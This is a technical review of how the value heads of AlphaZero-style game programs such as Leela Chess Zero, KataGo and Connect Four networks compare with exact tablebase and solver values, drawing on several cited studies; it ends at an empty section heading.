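The policy $\pi$ is that of the program that generated the training games, which is usually weaker than the program in a match. This is partly because training draws on a queue of recent games, as McGrath and colleagues describe, and some of those games come from earlier versions of the network. The program also plays less strongly because it chooses moves at random to keep the games varied, with probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the number of visits the search gave a move and $\tau$ is the temperature. Boige and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in training and 0.2 in evaluation.

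This difference can be large. Suppose that at each of White's three critical moves, the search gives 80 visits to the winning move and 20 to a drawing one. At a temperature of 1, White plays the winning move 80% of the time and wins 51.2% of the games. At 0.2, the visit counts are raised to the fifth power, so the odds of playing the winning move are 1,024 to 1 and White wins 99.7% of the games. The network and the search are the same in both cases, but the value head learns the lower figure. The program also adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities before each search, and Boige and colleagues gave this noise five times as much weight in training as in evaluation.

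One way to try to bring the value of a network's own play closer to the value of perfect play is to remove randomness from its self-play games. Leela Chess Zero's developers tried this for endgames in one of their small experimental networks. According to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019), the network was clearly weaker than its predecessor, perhaps because its training games were less varied.

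The value head can also be wrong about the expected result of the network's own play. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the search supplies a new policy target at every position, while independent value targets are scarce, which can slow the value head's training. In a 40-ply Connect Four game, for example, all 40 positions get their value target from the same result.

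### When the two values meet

The difference between the output and the exact value has two parts:

$$v - V^* = (v - V^{\pi}) + (V^{\pi} - V^*)$$

Only $v - V^{\pi}$ is an error under the network's training objective. If the value head outputs 0.55 for the three-move win, it is 0.45 below the exact value but only 0.038 above the own-play value, so it predicts its training target well. To separate this error from the rest of the gap, a researcher can estimate $V^{\pi}$ by having the program play many games from the same position, with its training settings, and averaging the results. With 400 games, that average would have a standard error of about 0.025. A solver can't replace these games, because its values don't depend on how the program plays.

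The two values are equal if neither side makes a mistake in any game that the program actually plays from the position. Mistakes it would make elsewhere don't matter. Since a result can differ from the exact value by at most 2,

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^*(s)| \le 2 \cdot P(\text{at least one mistake after } s)$$

Long wins are the hardest case. A player who finds each exact move with probability 0.99 has an own-play value of 0.97 for a win that needs three such moves, but only 0.74 for a win that needs thirty. To reach 0.97 in the longer win, the player would have to find each move with probability 0.999. In chess, the bound also fails if only moves that change the tablebase's result count as mistakes, because a player can fail to win by shuffling aimlessly without making such a move.

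The perfect-play and own-play values can also agree when the program plays badly. In a drawn position where both sides are equally likely to blunder and lose, the average result is 0. An own-play value of 0.5 could come from a won position that the program wins half the time and draws otherwise, or from a drawn position that the opponent loses half the time. No cutoff on the value head's output can separate these two cases, even if the output perfectly predicts the program's average results.

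Kong and colleagues found both agreement and disagreement between a program's own play and perfect play. Besides Connect Four, they trained AlphaZero networks on Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the upper-left corner loses. On 9×10 boards, the program's opening move was wrong in all 60 test games. On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, in sample games without random moves, it made a correct move whenever it had a winning position, so its own play achieved the exact value in those games.

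In Connect Four, 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) matched Pons's solver, but none of the 60 games matched it throughout. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because the solver's score also counts speed. But the first mismatch came at ply 0.87 on average, counting the opening move as ply 0, so some games must have differed from the solver on the opening move, which is a real mistake because only the centre column wins. A value head that accurately predicts this program's own results should therefore give the first player less than a certain win on the empty board.

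For a fallible player, the own-play value can be the better guide to a move. An early version of Leela consulted tablebases only for positions right after a capture or pawn move, and otherwise played on by itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that in a seven-piece position it gave a 99% chance of winning, Leela could give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because a certain win scored higher than 99%. It then had to win the ending without help, and sometimes drew or even lost. Leela's 99% was based on its own play, while the tablebase's 100% assumed perfect play that Leela couldn't produce.

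### Training on the best reply

A network can also learn values without waiting for a game's result. Boige and colleagues studied approximate value iteration, which applies the recursion for $V^*$ one move at a time. Leaving out an optional discount on later results, the target for position $s$ is

$$y(s) = \max_m \; -v_{\bar\theta}(s \cdot m)$$

where $v_{\bar\theta}$ is the network's current estimate, and the actual result takes its place if the move ends the game. The program evaluates every position it could move to, takes the best value for the side to move, and trains the network to output that value.

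In the three-move example, once the network has learned that the position after the last exact move is won, its target one move earlier is 1, the larger of 1 and 0. An AlphaZero network's average target there would be 0.8. The value of 1 then passes back one ply at a time, through the opponent's replies, to the start of the win. How often the player finds the winning moves doesn't affect the target, as long as the network evaluates the resulting positions correctly. With a separate table entry for every position, this procedure reaches $V^*$ after at most as many rounds as the longest game has plies.

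Random moves therefore do much less harm. The value-iteration program played a random move 30% of the time. This would badly distort targets based on game results, but here it affects only which positions get into the training data.

Training a network on its own estimates is risky because an error in one position can spread to others. Boige and colleagues note that their method combines three features that can make learning unstable: it uses a network instead of a table, trains on the network's own estimates, and learns about best play from games that contain other moves. Even so, none of their runs diverged. They suggest that errors may partly cancel because the sign of the value flips at each turn, so an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one ply earlier. They did not test this hypothesis.

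Targets can also fall between these two methods. For one experimental network, the Leela Chess Zero developers combined the game result with the search's evaluation of the position. A later blunder doesn't change that evaluation, so it affects the combined target less than it would affect the game result alone. They reported that the network was about as strong as the one before it.

### The two methods on Connect Four and Hex

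Boige and colleagues compared value iteration with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Both methods used the same game code, optimisation code and network design, except for the policy head that AlphaZero needs. Both collected the same number of training positions and made 2.4 million weight updates. AlphaZero searched with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per move. The researchers trained value iteration from 20 random seeds per game and each AlphaZero version from five.

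They tuned one exploration setting for each method, trying three values. The highest worked best for both, so a still higher value might improve either method. To check their AlphaZero implementation, they also evaluated AlphaZero.jl, an independently written Connect Four program that had a different type of network and used 600 simulations. Its results were similar in magnitude to those of their strongest AlphaZero version.

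The study uses three measures based on exact values:

- The value error is the average of $|V^*(s) - v(s)|$ over a fixed set of positions, 1,500 in the main Connect Four test and 445 in Hex.
- The regret is the average exact value lost by the chosen move. Turning a win into a draw costs 1 and turning it into a loss costs 2.
- The error rate is the share of games against the solver in which the program does worse than the exact value of the opening position. There were 406 openings in Connect Four and 128 in Hex.

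A program can have a large value error and no regret. This happens when every output is too high by the same large amount, because the program still ranks the moves correctly.

In these tests, the value-iteration program looked only one move ahead and played the move with the best value. Boige and colleagues plot the value errors, regrets and error rates as curves without listing the numbers, so the first three rows below give only the ordering they describe. The last row gives the average score in direct matches, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, with its 95% confidence interval.

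| Measure | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Lower for value iteration than for every AlphaZero version | Lower for value iteration than for every AlphaZero version |
| Regret | Close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | Lower for value iteration than for every AlphaZero version |
| Error rate against the solver | Close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | Lower for value iteration than for every AlphaZero version |
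| Value iteration's score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |

Hex has no draws, so a score of +0.38 means value iteration won 69% of the games. In Connect Four, AlphaZero was slightly but clearly ahead, although its values were less accurate. Its search compensated for this but used 512 network evaluations per move, compared with at most seven for value iteration. The 512-simulation version took about two days to train, while value iteration took two hours, though the hardware was not always the same.

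The larger value error is expected from AlphaZero's training target, but the study doesn't show how much of the error comes from the target. Boige and colleagues did not measure own-play values, so the error includes both the gap between own play and perfect play and any failure to predict the program's own results. AlphaZero's values became more accurate with larger searches. This fits the idea that stronger play brings the own-play value closer to the exact one, but less noisy results could also have helped.

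To test whether the more accurate values improve play, Boige and colleagues used value iteration's network to evaluate positions in AlphaZero's search, but kept AlphaZero's policy head for selecting which moves to explore. With the same number of simulations, the swap lowered the error rate against the solver at every search size in both games. The gap between AlphaZero's values and the exact ones therefore led to worse play, at least against a perfect opponent, even if part of that gap was not an error under the network's own objective.

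The swap could have helped even if value iteration's values were no more accurate. AlphaZero's search adds a bonus for unexplored moves to each move's value, and the researchers had tuned this bonus for AlphaZero's own values. If value iteration's outputs lie closer to +1 and −1, the bonus has less influence and the search concentrates on fewer moves, which might improve play by itself. A further test in Connect Four avoids this problem by removing the policy head and using a plain minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and depends only on how the values rank the positions. Value iteration's network still did markedly better, so it seems to rank positions more accurately.

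Boige and colleagues could check exact values only in Connect Four, 7×7 Hex and artificial games that they generated with known values. They did not test chess or full-size Go. In Othello and 9×9 Go, a one-move lookahead using value iteration's values lost to MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-type program, although adding those values to MiniZero's search made it stronger. Those matches don't measure how far either program is from perfect play. Boige and colleagues suggest that tree search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values, but they don't conclude that it is unnecessary.

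### Draws and distance

The expected result alone can't distinguish a quiet draw from a position that either side might win. A position that always ends in a draw and one that ends in a win half the time and a loss half the time both have an own-play value of 0. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the project's networks have predicted separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. One sample output gives a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The expected result is the win probability minus the loss probability, or +0.114.

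The three outputs are still probabilities for imperfect games, even though they look like a win/draw/loss label. For the three-move win, a head trained on the games themselves should output 51.2% win and 48.8% draw. A researcher who takes the most probable result would count this as a win, in agreement with the tablebase. If White found each move with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8, the win probability would fall to 49.3%, and the same researcher would count a draw, although the exact value would still be a win.

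Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes settings that adjust Leela's predicted chances of a win, draw or loss to the players' ratings, so the predicted chance of a draw can change even when the position doesn't. The position's exact value stays the same, so anyone comparing Leela with a tablebase should turn these settings off or report them.

Training on results alone also gives a network little incentive to record how far away a win is. If a strong player wins nearly every time from both a mate in two and a mate in twenty, its own-play value is close to 1 in both positions, and telling them apart improves the value head's predictions by almost nothing. A weaker player has more chances to go wrong in the longer win, so its own-play value contains some information about distance, as with the values 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 in the example. This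 information fades as the player improves. Distance might therefore be easier to probe in a weaker network than in a stronger one, although the stronger one plays the endings better.

Discounting later results would make the value depend on how far away the end of the game is. If the value shrinks by 1% for each ply after the first, a win on the third ply is worth 0.98 and a win on the forty-first is worth 0.67. Leela's developers instead added a separate output, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists possible uses for this output, including choosing shorter wins, which might reduce aimless shuffling, and managing time on the clock.

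The moves-left head predicts how many moves remain in the game, which isn't the same as a distance label. If half the games from a position end in mate after three moves and the other half in a draw after 43, the average is 23 moves, though mate is three moves away. The head also predicts a number for drawn positions, which have no distance to mate. Representing progress towards the end of the game still helps the network make this prediction, so its shared layers may well contain more information about distance than those of a network trained on results alone.

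### Tablebase results in Leela's training data

Leela's own documentation confirms that the project has used tablebase results to correct its training games. killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, introduced the idea as an experiment in a training run called test30. The procedure was as follows:

1. Volunteers' computers generate self-play games without using tablebases.
2. The project's server goes through each game and stops at a position with five or fewer pieces if the last move was a capture or pawn move and neither side can castle.
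3. It looks up this position's result and assigns it to all the earlier positions in the game, replacing the actual result.
4. It continues to the next such position and assigns that result to the positions since the previous stop.

Right after a capture or pawn move, the fifty-move count is zero, the value assumed in the tablebase. The correction also affects positions with far more than five pieces. If a game reaches a won five-piece ending that the program then fails to win, every earlier position, back to the opening, still gets a target of +1.

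However, the corrected targets are not always exact values. Suppose White enters a won five-piece ending, makes a mistake, and then captures a piece, which leads to a drawn four-piece ending. Under step 4, all the positions between the two stops count as draws, including those that were still won before the mistake. The targets depend on the program's own play up to the next capture or pawn move and on perfect play after that, so the average target lies somewhere between the own-play value and the exact value.

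According to Leela Chess Zero, its developers later gave a network called T40.T8.610 additional training with corrections from larger, seven-piece tablebases, and the network won season 15 of the computer chess championship TCEC. They also tried to teach another network to finish endgames faster by adjusting its policy targets based on distance to zeroing, but turned this off because it interfered with another experimental setting.

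Leela Chess Zero's current overview still lists a program called the Rescorer in the training pipeline. It checks positions against Syzygy tables and whether a move was an intentional blunder, then updates the training data. Correcting for intentional blunders also moves the targets away from the results of the noisy training games, even in positions with too many pieces for a tablebase. The overview doesn't list which runs used these corrections. According to an Ecosyste.ms description of a rescoring notebook, all of Leela's best networks did, but that page isn't part of the project's own documentation.

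In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user called nabildanial blamed rescoring for the way test30 networks shuffled their pieces in won endings until the fifty-move limit was near. Nobody in the thread tested this, but it is plausible, because if every position in a stretch of a won ending has a target of +1, the value head isn't trained to rate progress above shuffling.

A Leela network may therefore agree with a tablebase partly because the tablebase helped to train it. This matters if the question is whether self-play alone leads to exact values, or if a researcher wants to treat the labels as independent of the network's training, but not if a study only measures the network's accuracy. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because Silver and colleagues trained it without tablebases. With Leela, the researcher has to find out how the network was trained, including where its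 games came from. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* explains that community members often train new networks on games from the official runs. Such a network learns from the results of another network's play, along with any corrections already in the data.

Leela's test30 run used tablebase rescoring, and test20, the main run at the time, did not. Comparing them doesn't show how much the tablebases alone contributed, because the developers also changed how they set test30's initial random weights and how fast its first few networks learned.

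## How closely do networks' outputs match the exact values?

Networks of the AlphaZero type usually choose a move that keeps the exact value, at least in small chess endings, but the numbers from their value heads can be far from +1, 0 or −1. "Agreement with the exact value" can mean any of three things:

- The sign is right if the output favours the side that wins under perfect play. For drawn positions, the researcher has to decide how close to zero the output must be.
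- The ranking is right if the network's top-rated move keeps the exact value.
- The magnitude is right if the output $v$ is close to the exact value $V^*$, so that $|v - V^*|$ is small.

Small enough errors guarantee the right ranking. If the value head is off by less than 0.5 for every position the player can move to, any winning move gets more than 0.5 and any drawing move gets less, so the top-rated move is correct. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee small errors, because outputs that are all too high by the same amount still rank the moves correctly.

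Boige and colleagues used two metrics: value error, which measures magnitude, and regret, which depends on the ranking of moves. Most other studies measured only whether the chosen move was correct, which requires just the move and a table or solver to check it against. That move may come from the policy head or a tree search, so a good result doesn't show that the value head ranks moves correctly by itself.

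### Moves in small chess endings

In 2021, Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on three endings with three pieces and on six four-piece endings in which each side has a king and one other piece. They used every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move worsens the exact value, counting mirror images once. They didn't count a slow win as a mistake.

They compared two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the run's best up to May 2021, and the weak one had received only 60 updates since random play. The weak network was also smaller, so the difference between them isn't purely due to training. The table shows the number of mistakes, and its endgame names leave out the kings. The counts for 1,600 simulations come from the longer account by Haque and colleagues.

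| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v nothing | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
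| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Without search, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions, a rate of 0.23%. It made 714 mistakes with 400 simulations and 89 with 1,600, or about one in 230,000 positions. The weak network's rate was 10% without search and 0.39% with 1,600 simulations, so the strong network's policy head alone did better than the weak network with its longest search.

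The study tested single moves, so it doesn't show whether Leela would go on to win from the winning positions. Some of the agreement could come from tablebase corrections to the training games, which Leela's developers have used in other runs.

The error rate was higher with five pieces. Haque and colleagues took a 1% sample of queen and rook against queen, which left 830,716 positions where a mistake was possible. The strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of these without search, 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600. But they chose this ending partly because it is difficult, so an extra piece may not raise the error rate this much in other endings. Without search, the network also made mistakes in 5.2% of drawn positions, compared with 1.1% of won ones.

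### Decision depth

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth, a rough measure of how far ahead a player might need to look, to find out which ones cause mistakes. For a won position, it is the distance to mate in plies. For a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after a losing move. A drawn position with three losing moves that allow mate in 15, 15 and 17 plies therefore has a decision depth of 17.

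The measure is rough because a player rarely has to calculate all the way to mate, since winning the opponent's queen, for example, can decide the game much earlier. In the queen-and-rook ending, the longest win takes 131 plies, but the policy head gave the highest probability to a winning first move, and the value head also rated that move highest.

Without search, the strong network's error rate tended to be highest at decision depths with few positions, even when those depths were small, so it didn't simply rise with depth. The network may have seen fewer such positions in training, but Haque and colleagues didn't count positions in the training games, and a depth that is rare in a complete list of positions may not be rare in play. Error rates calculated from few positions are also more likely to be extreme by chance, which could explain some of the pattern.

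In queen against rook, tree search with 400 simulations removed all the mistakes at low decision depths, and the remaining mistakes had no clear relationship to the number of positions at each depth. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, put the limit at 35 plies, below which no mistakes remained. This limit doesn't hold for every ending, since a few shallow mistakes survived in queen against queen and pawn against queen.

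A tree search examines the moves that follow, so it can correct a bad first guess when the consequences are only a few moves away. Further from the end of the game, it depends more on the value head's estimates.

### A queen ending and a rook ending

Haque and colleagues left a systematic test of the value head to future work, but reported its outputs for several positions. They chose most of these because the policy head or the search had made an error, so the outputs show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. The table gives two of the positions, with the exact value and the value head's output both scored from the perspective of the player making the move.

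| Ending | Move | Exact value | Policy probability | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | Queen to g1 | +1 | 0.0974 | 0.3477 |
| Queen v queen | Queen to a1 | 0 | 0.1065 | 0.0067 |
| Pawn v rook | King to d3 | +1 | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| Pawn v rook | King to d5 | +1 | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |
| Pawn v rook | King to c3 | 0 | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |

In the queen ending, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, and it is Black's turn. Moving the queen to g1 forces mate within five plies, while moving it to a1 only draws. The policy head slightly favours the drawing move, but the value head ranks the two correctly. The tree search combines both outputs. At each step it follows the move with the highest

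$$Q(s, m) + c\,P(s, m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s, m)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found below the move so far, $P$ is its policy probability, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all moves, $N(s, m)$ is the number of visits to this one, and $c$ controls exploration. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has made 16 visits, one of them to each of these two moves. The second term is then twice the policy probability. The drawing move scores 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22 and the winning move 0.35 + 0.19 = 0.54, so the value head's preference easily outweighs the policy head's. In the actual search, the winning move took the lead after only a few simulations.

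The magnitude is still poor. An output of 0.35 for a forced win is 0.65 too low. Rounding outputs to the nearest exact value would count the position as a draw, though counting everything above 0.2 as a win would classify it correctly. Leela's own mistakes probably don't explain the gap either. Leela finds the winning move after a few simulations and mate is close, so it should nearly always win from here, and the own-play value is probably near +1 as well.

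The value head causes the problem in the rook ending. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion, and Black's rook on b4 is giving check. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, although mate takes 59 plies, and moving it to c3 draws. The value head's output of 0.85 for the move to d3 is fairly accurate, but its error on the drawing move is so large that it gives that move 0.91, more than either winning move. The policy head also favours the drawing move.

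Because both outputs are wrong, the search has to go deep enough to reach the moves' later consequences. The drawing move has the highest average value for about the first 6,000 simulations, and the search switches to a winning move only at about 12,000. Leela used 800 simulations per move in self-play.

Search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In another position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, and the policy head ranks this move first. But the value head scores both this move and a drawing king move between 0.10 and 0.15, and the search picks the king move with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

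If White plays correctly, both players promote, and White then gives three checks in a row. The last check wins the new black queen, which stands behind the king. After this check, the value head outputs 0.99 for White. The exact value is +1 throughout, but the outputs early in the line are close to zero. The search chooses the winning move from about 2,700 simulations onward, when it has reached enough of the later positions to raise the move's average value.

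In an ending with queen and rook against queen, the search took much longer to settle on a winning move. The policy head chose a winning move, and so did the search for the first 36 simulations, but the search then chose drawing moves until it had run more than 80,000. Such cases are rare. Haque and colleagues list 19 four-piece positions, out of 20.6 million, where the strong network's policy head was right and searches of all three sizes were wrong, and 27 in the five-piece sample.

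### Outputs that favour the wrong side

In Haque's examples, the winning moves had positive values, but value heads can also favour the side that loses with perfect play. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value head with the exact value of every legal position. With tree search, the trained program played optimally against a perfect opponent.

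The study measured the squared error, $(v - V^*)^2$, which can be at most 1 in a drawn position and 4 in a won or lost one, so any error above 1 means that the output favoured the wrong side. Errors clustered noticeably just above 1 and again above 3.5. An error above 3.5 means that the value head scored a won position below −0.87 or a lost position above +0.87. In some of these positions, the policy head chose the winning move even though the value head predicted a loss.

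The policy and value heads can contradict each other because no term in AlphaZero's loss requires them to agree. The value errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. A program that always plays well from the empty board rarely reaches most other positions, so it can play perfectly without evaluating them correctly.

Grupen and colleagues changed training in two ways. For some self-play moves, the program chose its move by comparing the value head's outputs one move ahead, so that poor values led to poor play. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy for which the value head's output differed most from its original output. Together, the changes reduced the average value error by up to 55% across tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

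In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a chess network's policy and value heads tended to fail together on puzzles with a winning solution. The value head's average win probability was 63.0% when the policy head found the solution and 21.6% when it did not. In the missed puzzles, the value head on average gave a loss a higher probability than a win, even though the position was winning. The labels here are puzzle solutions, not tablebase values, so they are less certain than the labels in the endgame studies.

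### Stockfish and Leela

Researchers have also compared tablebases with networks that aren't AlphaZero-style. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1, which by then used a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions. The tests covered four three-piece endings, seven four-piece endings, and a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings. The table gives the share of mistakes without search in all seven four-piece endings and two of the five-piece ones.

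| Ending | Won positions: Stockfish | Won positions: Leela | Drawn positions: Stockfish | Drawn positions: Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v bishop | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| Queen v queen | 1.93% | 1.57% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
| Queen v rook | 0.96% | 0.79% | 9.65% | 4.60% |
| Rook v rook | 1.63% | 0.23% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| Pawn v pawn | 1.60% | 1.82% | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| Rook v pawn | 3.56% | 1.17% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
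| Queen v pawn | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.50% | 3.55% |

Leela made fewer mistakes than Stockfish in the drawn positions of all seven four-piece endings, and in the won positions of four of them. Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece endings and in the three-piece endings where mistakes occurred. Over the whole test, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. These averages depend heavily on which endings are in the test.

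The comparison may also be unfair to Stockfish. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating setting allowed. Stockfish plays below full strength by sometimes deliberately choosing weaker moves, so some of its mistakes may come from this setting rather than its network. "Without search" also can't mean quite the same thing for both programs, because Stockfish's network only evaluates positions and has no policy head to suggest a move.

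Differences between versions of Leela can be as large as the differences between Leela and Stockfish. In the 2023 test, Leela made 173 mistakes in won positions with a queen against a bare king, where Haque's strong network had made none. In rook against rook, it made 9,150, compared with 252 two years earlier. The two studies selected positions differently, but this can't explain so large a gap, since the total number of rook positions was similar. Leela's error counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network and settings were used.

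The two programs also made different kinds of mistakes. Sadmine and colleagues checked whether the winning side was attacking the pawn in won positions where the losing side had a single pawn. When the winning side had a queen and rook, it was attacking the pawn in 87% of Stockfish's mistakes but in 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly. For Leela, the pawn was under attack less often in the mistakes than in the other positions, both in this ending and in the seven others they checked.

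Sadmine and colleagues also tested both programs with a 400-position search on four sets of endgames: wins and draws in rook against pawn, draws in queen against rook, and wins in rook against rook. Both programs improved greatly, and Leela still did better. The sets were chosen because the programs differed most on them without search, so the result doesn't show which program is better in general.

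### KataGo in solved Go endgames

In Go, the board fills with stones as the game goes on, so late positions are too varied for a table like those in chess. But solvers can find perfect play in some puzzles where safe stones divide the board into independent regions. The solver analyses each region separately, calculates each move's gain, and looks for a move whose gain is at least as good as all the others. If none exists, it searches among the best candidates.

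In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on puzzles of this kind. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and follows AlphaZero's design with several additions. The 22 original puzzles come from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each one, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake by White reverses the result.

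KataGo found the puzzles much harder than Leela found small chess endings. On the original 22 puzzles, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits. A smaller, weaker network did so 40% and 44% of the time. Husna and Müller also modified nine of the puzzles so that the solver could analyse them, had it play them to the end, and tested the 126 positions that arose. The strong network scored 94% on these positions without search and 98% with it. They tend to be easier because fewer points remain in dispute and more of the moves win.

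More search didn't reliably help the strong network, whose success rate rose and then fell as the researchers doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. When KataGo played the solver from won positions in these played-out games, it kept the win in 109 of 120 games.

In most of the played-out positions, one gain was at least as good as all the others. For these positions, Husna and Müller also used the solver to test whether KataGo chose a move with that gain, not only whether it chose a winning move. Without search, the strong network chose a winning move in 93% of them but a move with the best gain in only 82%. Training may do little to teach KataGo the difference when either move wins.

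In puzzle C.3, KataGo gets both the sign of the value and the ranking of the moves wrong. White's only winning move is at K1. The policy head gives it 10%, compared with 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. Haque and colleagues report that the search estimates White's chance of winning at around 30–34%, although the true figure is 100%. This is about −0.4 to −0.3 on the scale from −1 to +1, which wrongly indicates a loss for White. The winning move gets no clear advantage over the losing ones, and the search still hasn't chosen it after more than 200,000 visits.

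KataGo makes the opposite error on the modified version of puzzle C.11, giving high win rates to losing moves as well as winning ones. After 1,600 visits it picks one of the four winning moves, but with a longer search it switches to a losing one. Its evaluation of the starting position seems correct because White is winning, so a researcher would find the error only by comparing the positions after each move.

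These puzzles are deliberately difficult, and a half-point margin leaves no room for error. The results are therefore weak evidence of KataGo's accuracy in ordinary games, where one side is often further ahead.

### Connect Four and Chomp, with and without a solver's help

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues measured how often AlphaZero networks matched a solver in Connect Four and in Chomp, the game of removing squares from a grid. The networks used 800 simulations per move in Chomp. Because the Connect Four solver also counts speed, the 78.5% match rate there understates how often the program kept the exact value. In one sample game, eight of the 39 moves differed from the solver's, but only five changed the result:

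| Ply (opening move = 0) | Player | Change for that player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | Win to loss |
| 9 | Second | Win to draw |
| 10 | First | Draw to loss |
| 13 | Second | Win to draw |
| 21 | Second | Draw to loss |

The program matched the solver on 79% of the moves and kept the exact value on 87%. The 17 moves after ply 21 were all correct, and the first player won. This result agrees with the exact value of the empty board, although both sides made mistakes.

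In Chomp, every mismatch is a real mistake. The solver labels each position with its Grundy number, the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that no position reachable in one move has. The player to move is losing exactly when this number is 0, so a correct move from a won position leaves the opponent with 0. Kong and colleagues counted only won positions, because every move from a lost one also loses.

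AlphaZero found a correct move in 487 of 800 won positions (61%) on a 9×10 board and in 484 of 1,021 (47%) on a 10×11 board. In the sample games, the mistakes came while the board was still large, and later moves were nearly all correct. Giving the network the last three positions instead of one lowered its accuracy on the smaller board and changed it little on the larger one.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. The new loss was

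$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the extra term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ rewards the policy head for giving high probability to the solver's best moves, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search and the value head's targets stayed the same. Each full-game figure in the next table comes from 60 games with three separately trained networks. The last two columns use positions that the researchers reached by random moves.

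| Game | Full games, ordinary training | Full games, with solver | Games without a mismatch, with solver | Random positions, ordinary training | Random positions, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 17 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 14 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

With ordinary training, all 60 games had at least one mismatch in all three settings. The solver's help made a large difference in Chomp and a smaller one in Connect Four, where it delayed the first mismatch from ply 0.9 to ply 5.3 on average. The abstract on the ICML conference page for the same work by Kong and colleagues calls the assisted program's Connect Four play "near-perfect", which overstates its accuracy, since the program departed from the solver in every game. On the 10×11 Chomp board,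 the assisted program never made a mistake from the usual starting position but made mistakes from six of the 35 random ones.

These figures describe the full program's moves. Kong and colleagues didn't report the value head's error, but they did check how often a player in a lost position went on to win. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions (14%) with ordinary training and 150 of 863 (17%) with the solver's help. If such games occur in training, they push the value head towards +1 in positions where the exact value is −1. The solver's answers don't correct this because they are used to train only the policy head.

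## Can the exact value be read from a network's hidden layers?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted probes on the hidden layers of a chess, Connect Four or Hex network to exact values. Researchers have compared the moves and value-head outputs of game-playing networks with solvers' answers, and they have fitted probes to many other labels. Existing tables and solvers make the experiment practical. The closest precedent is a 2022 study of Hex, in which the labels were patterns of stones rather than game results.

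### The experiment step by step

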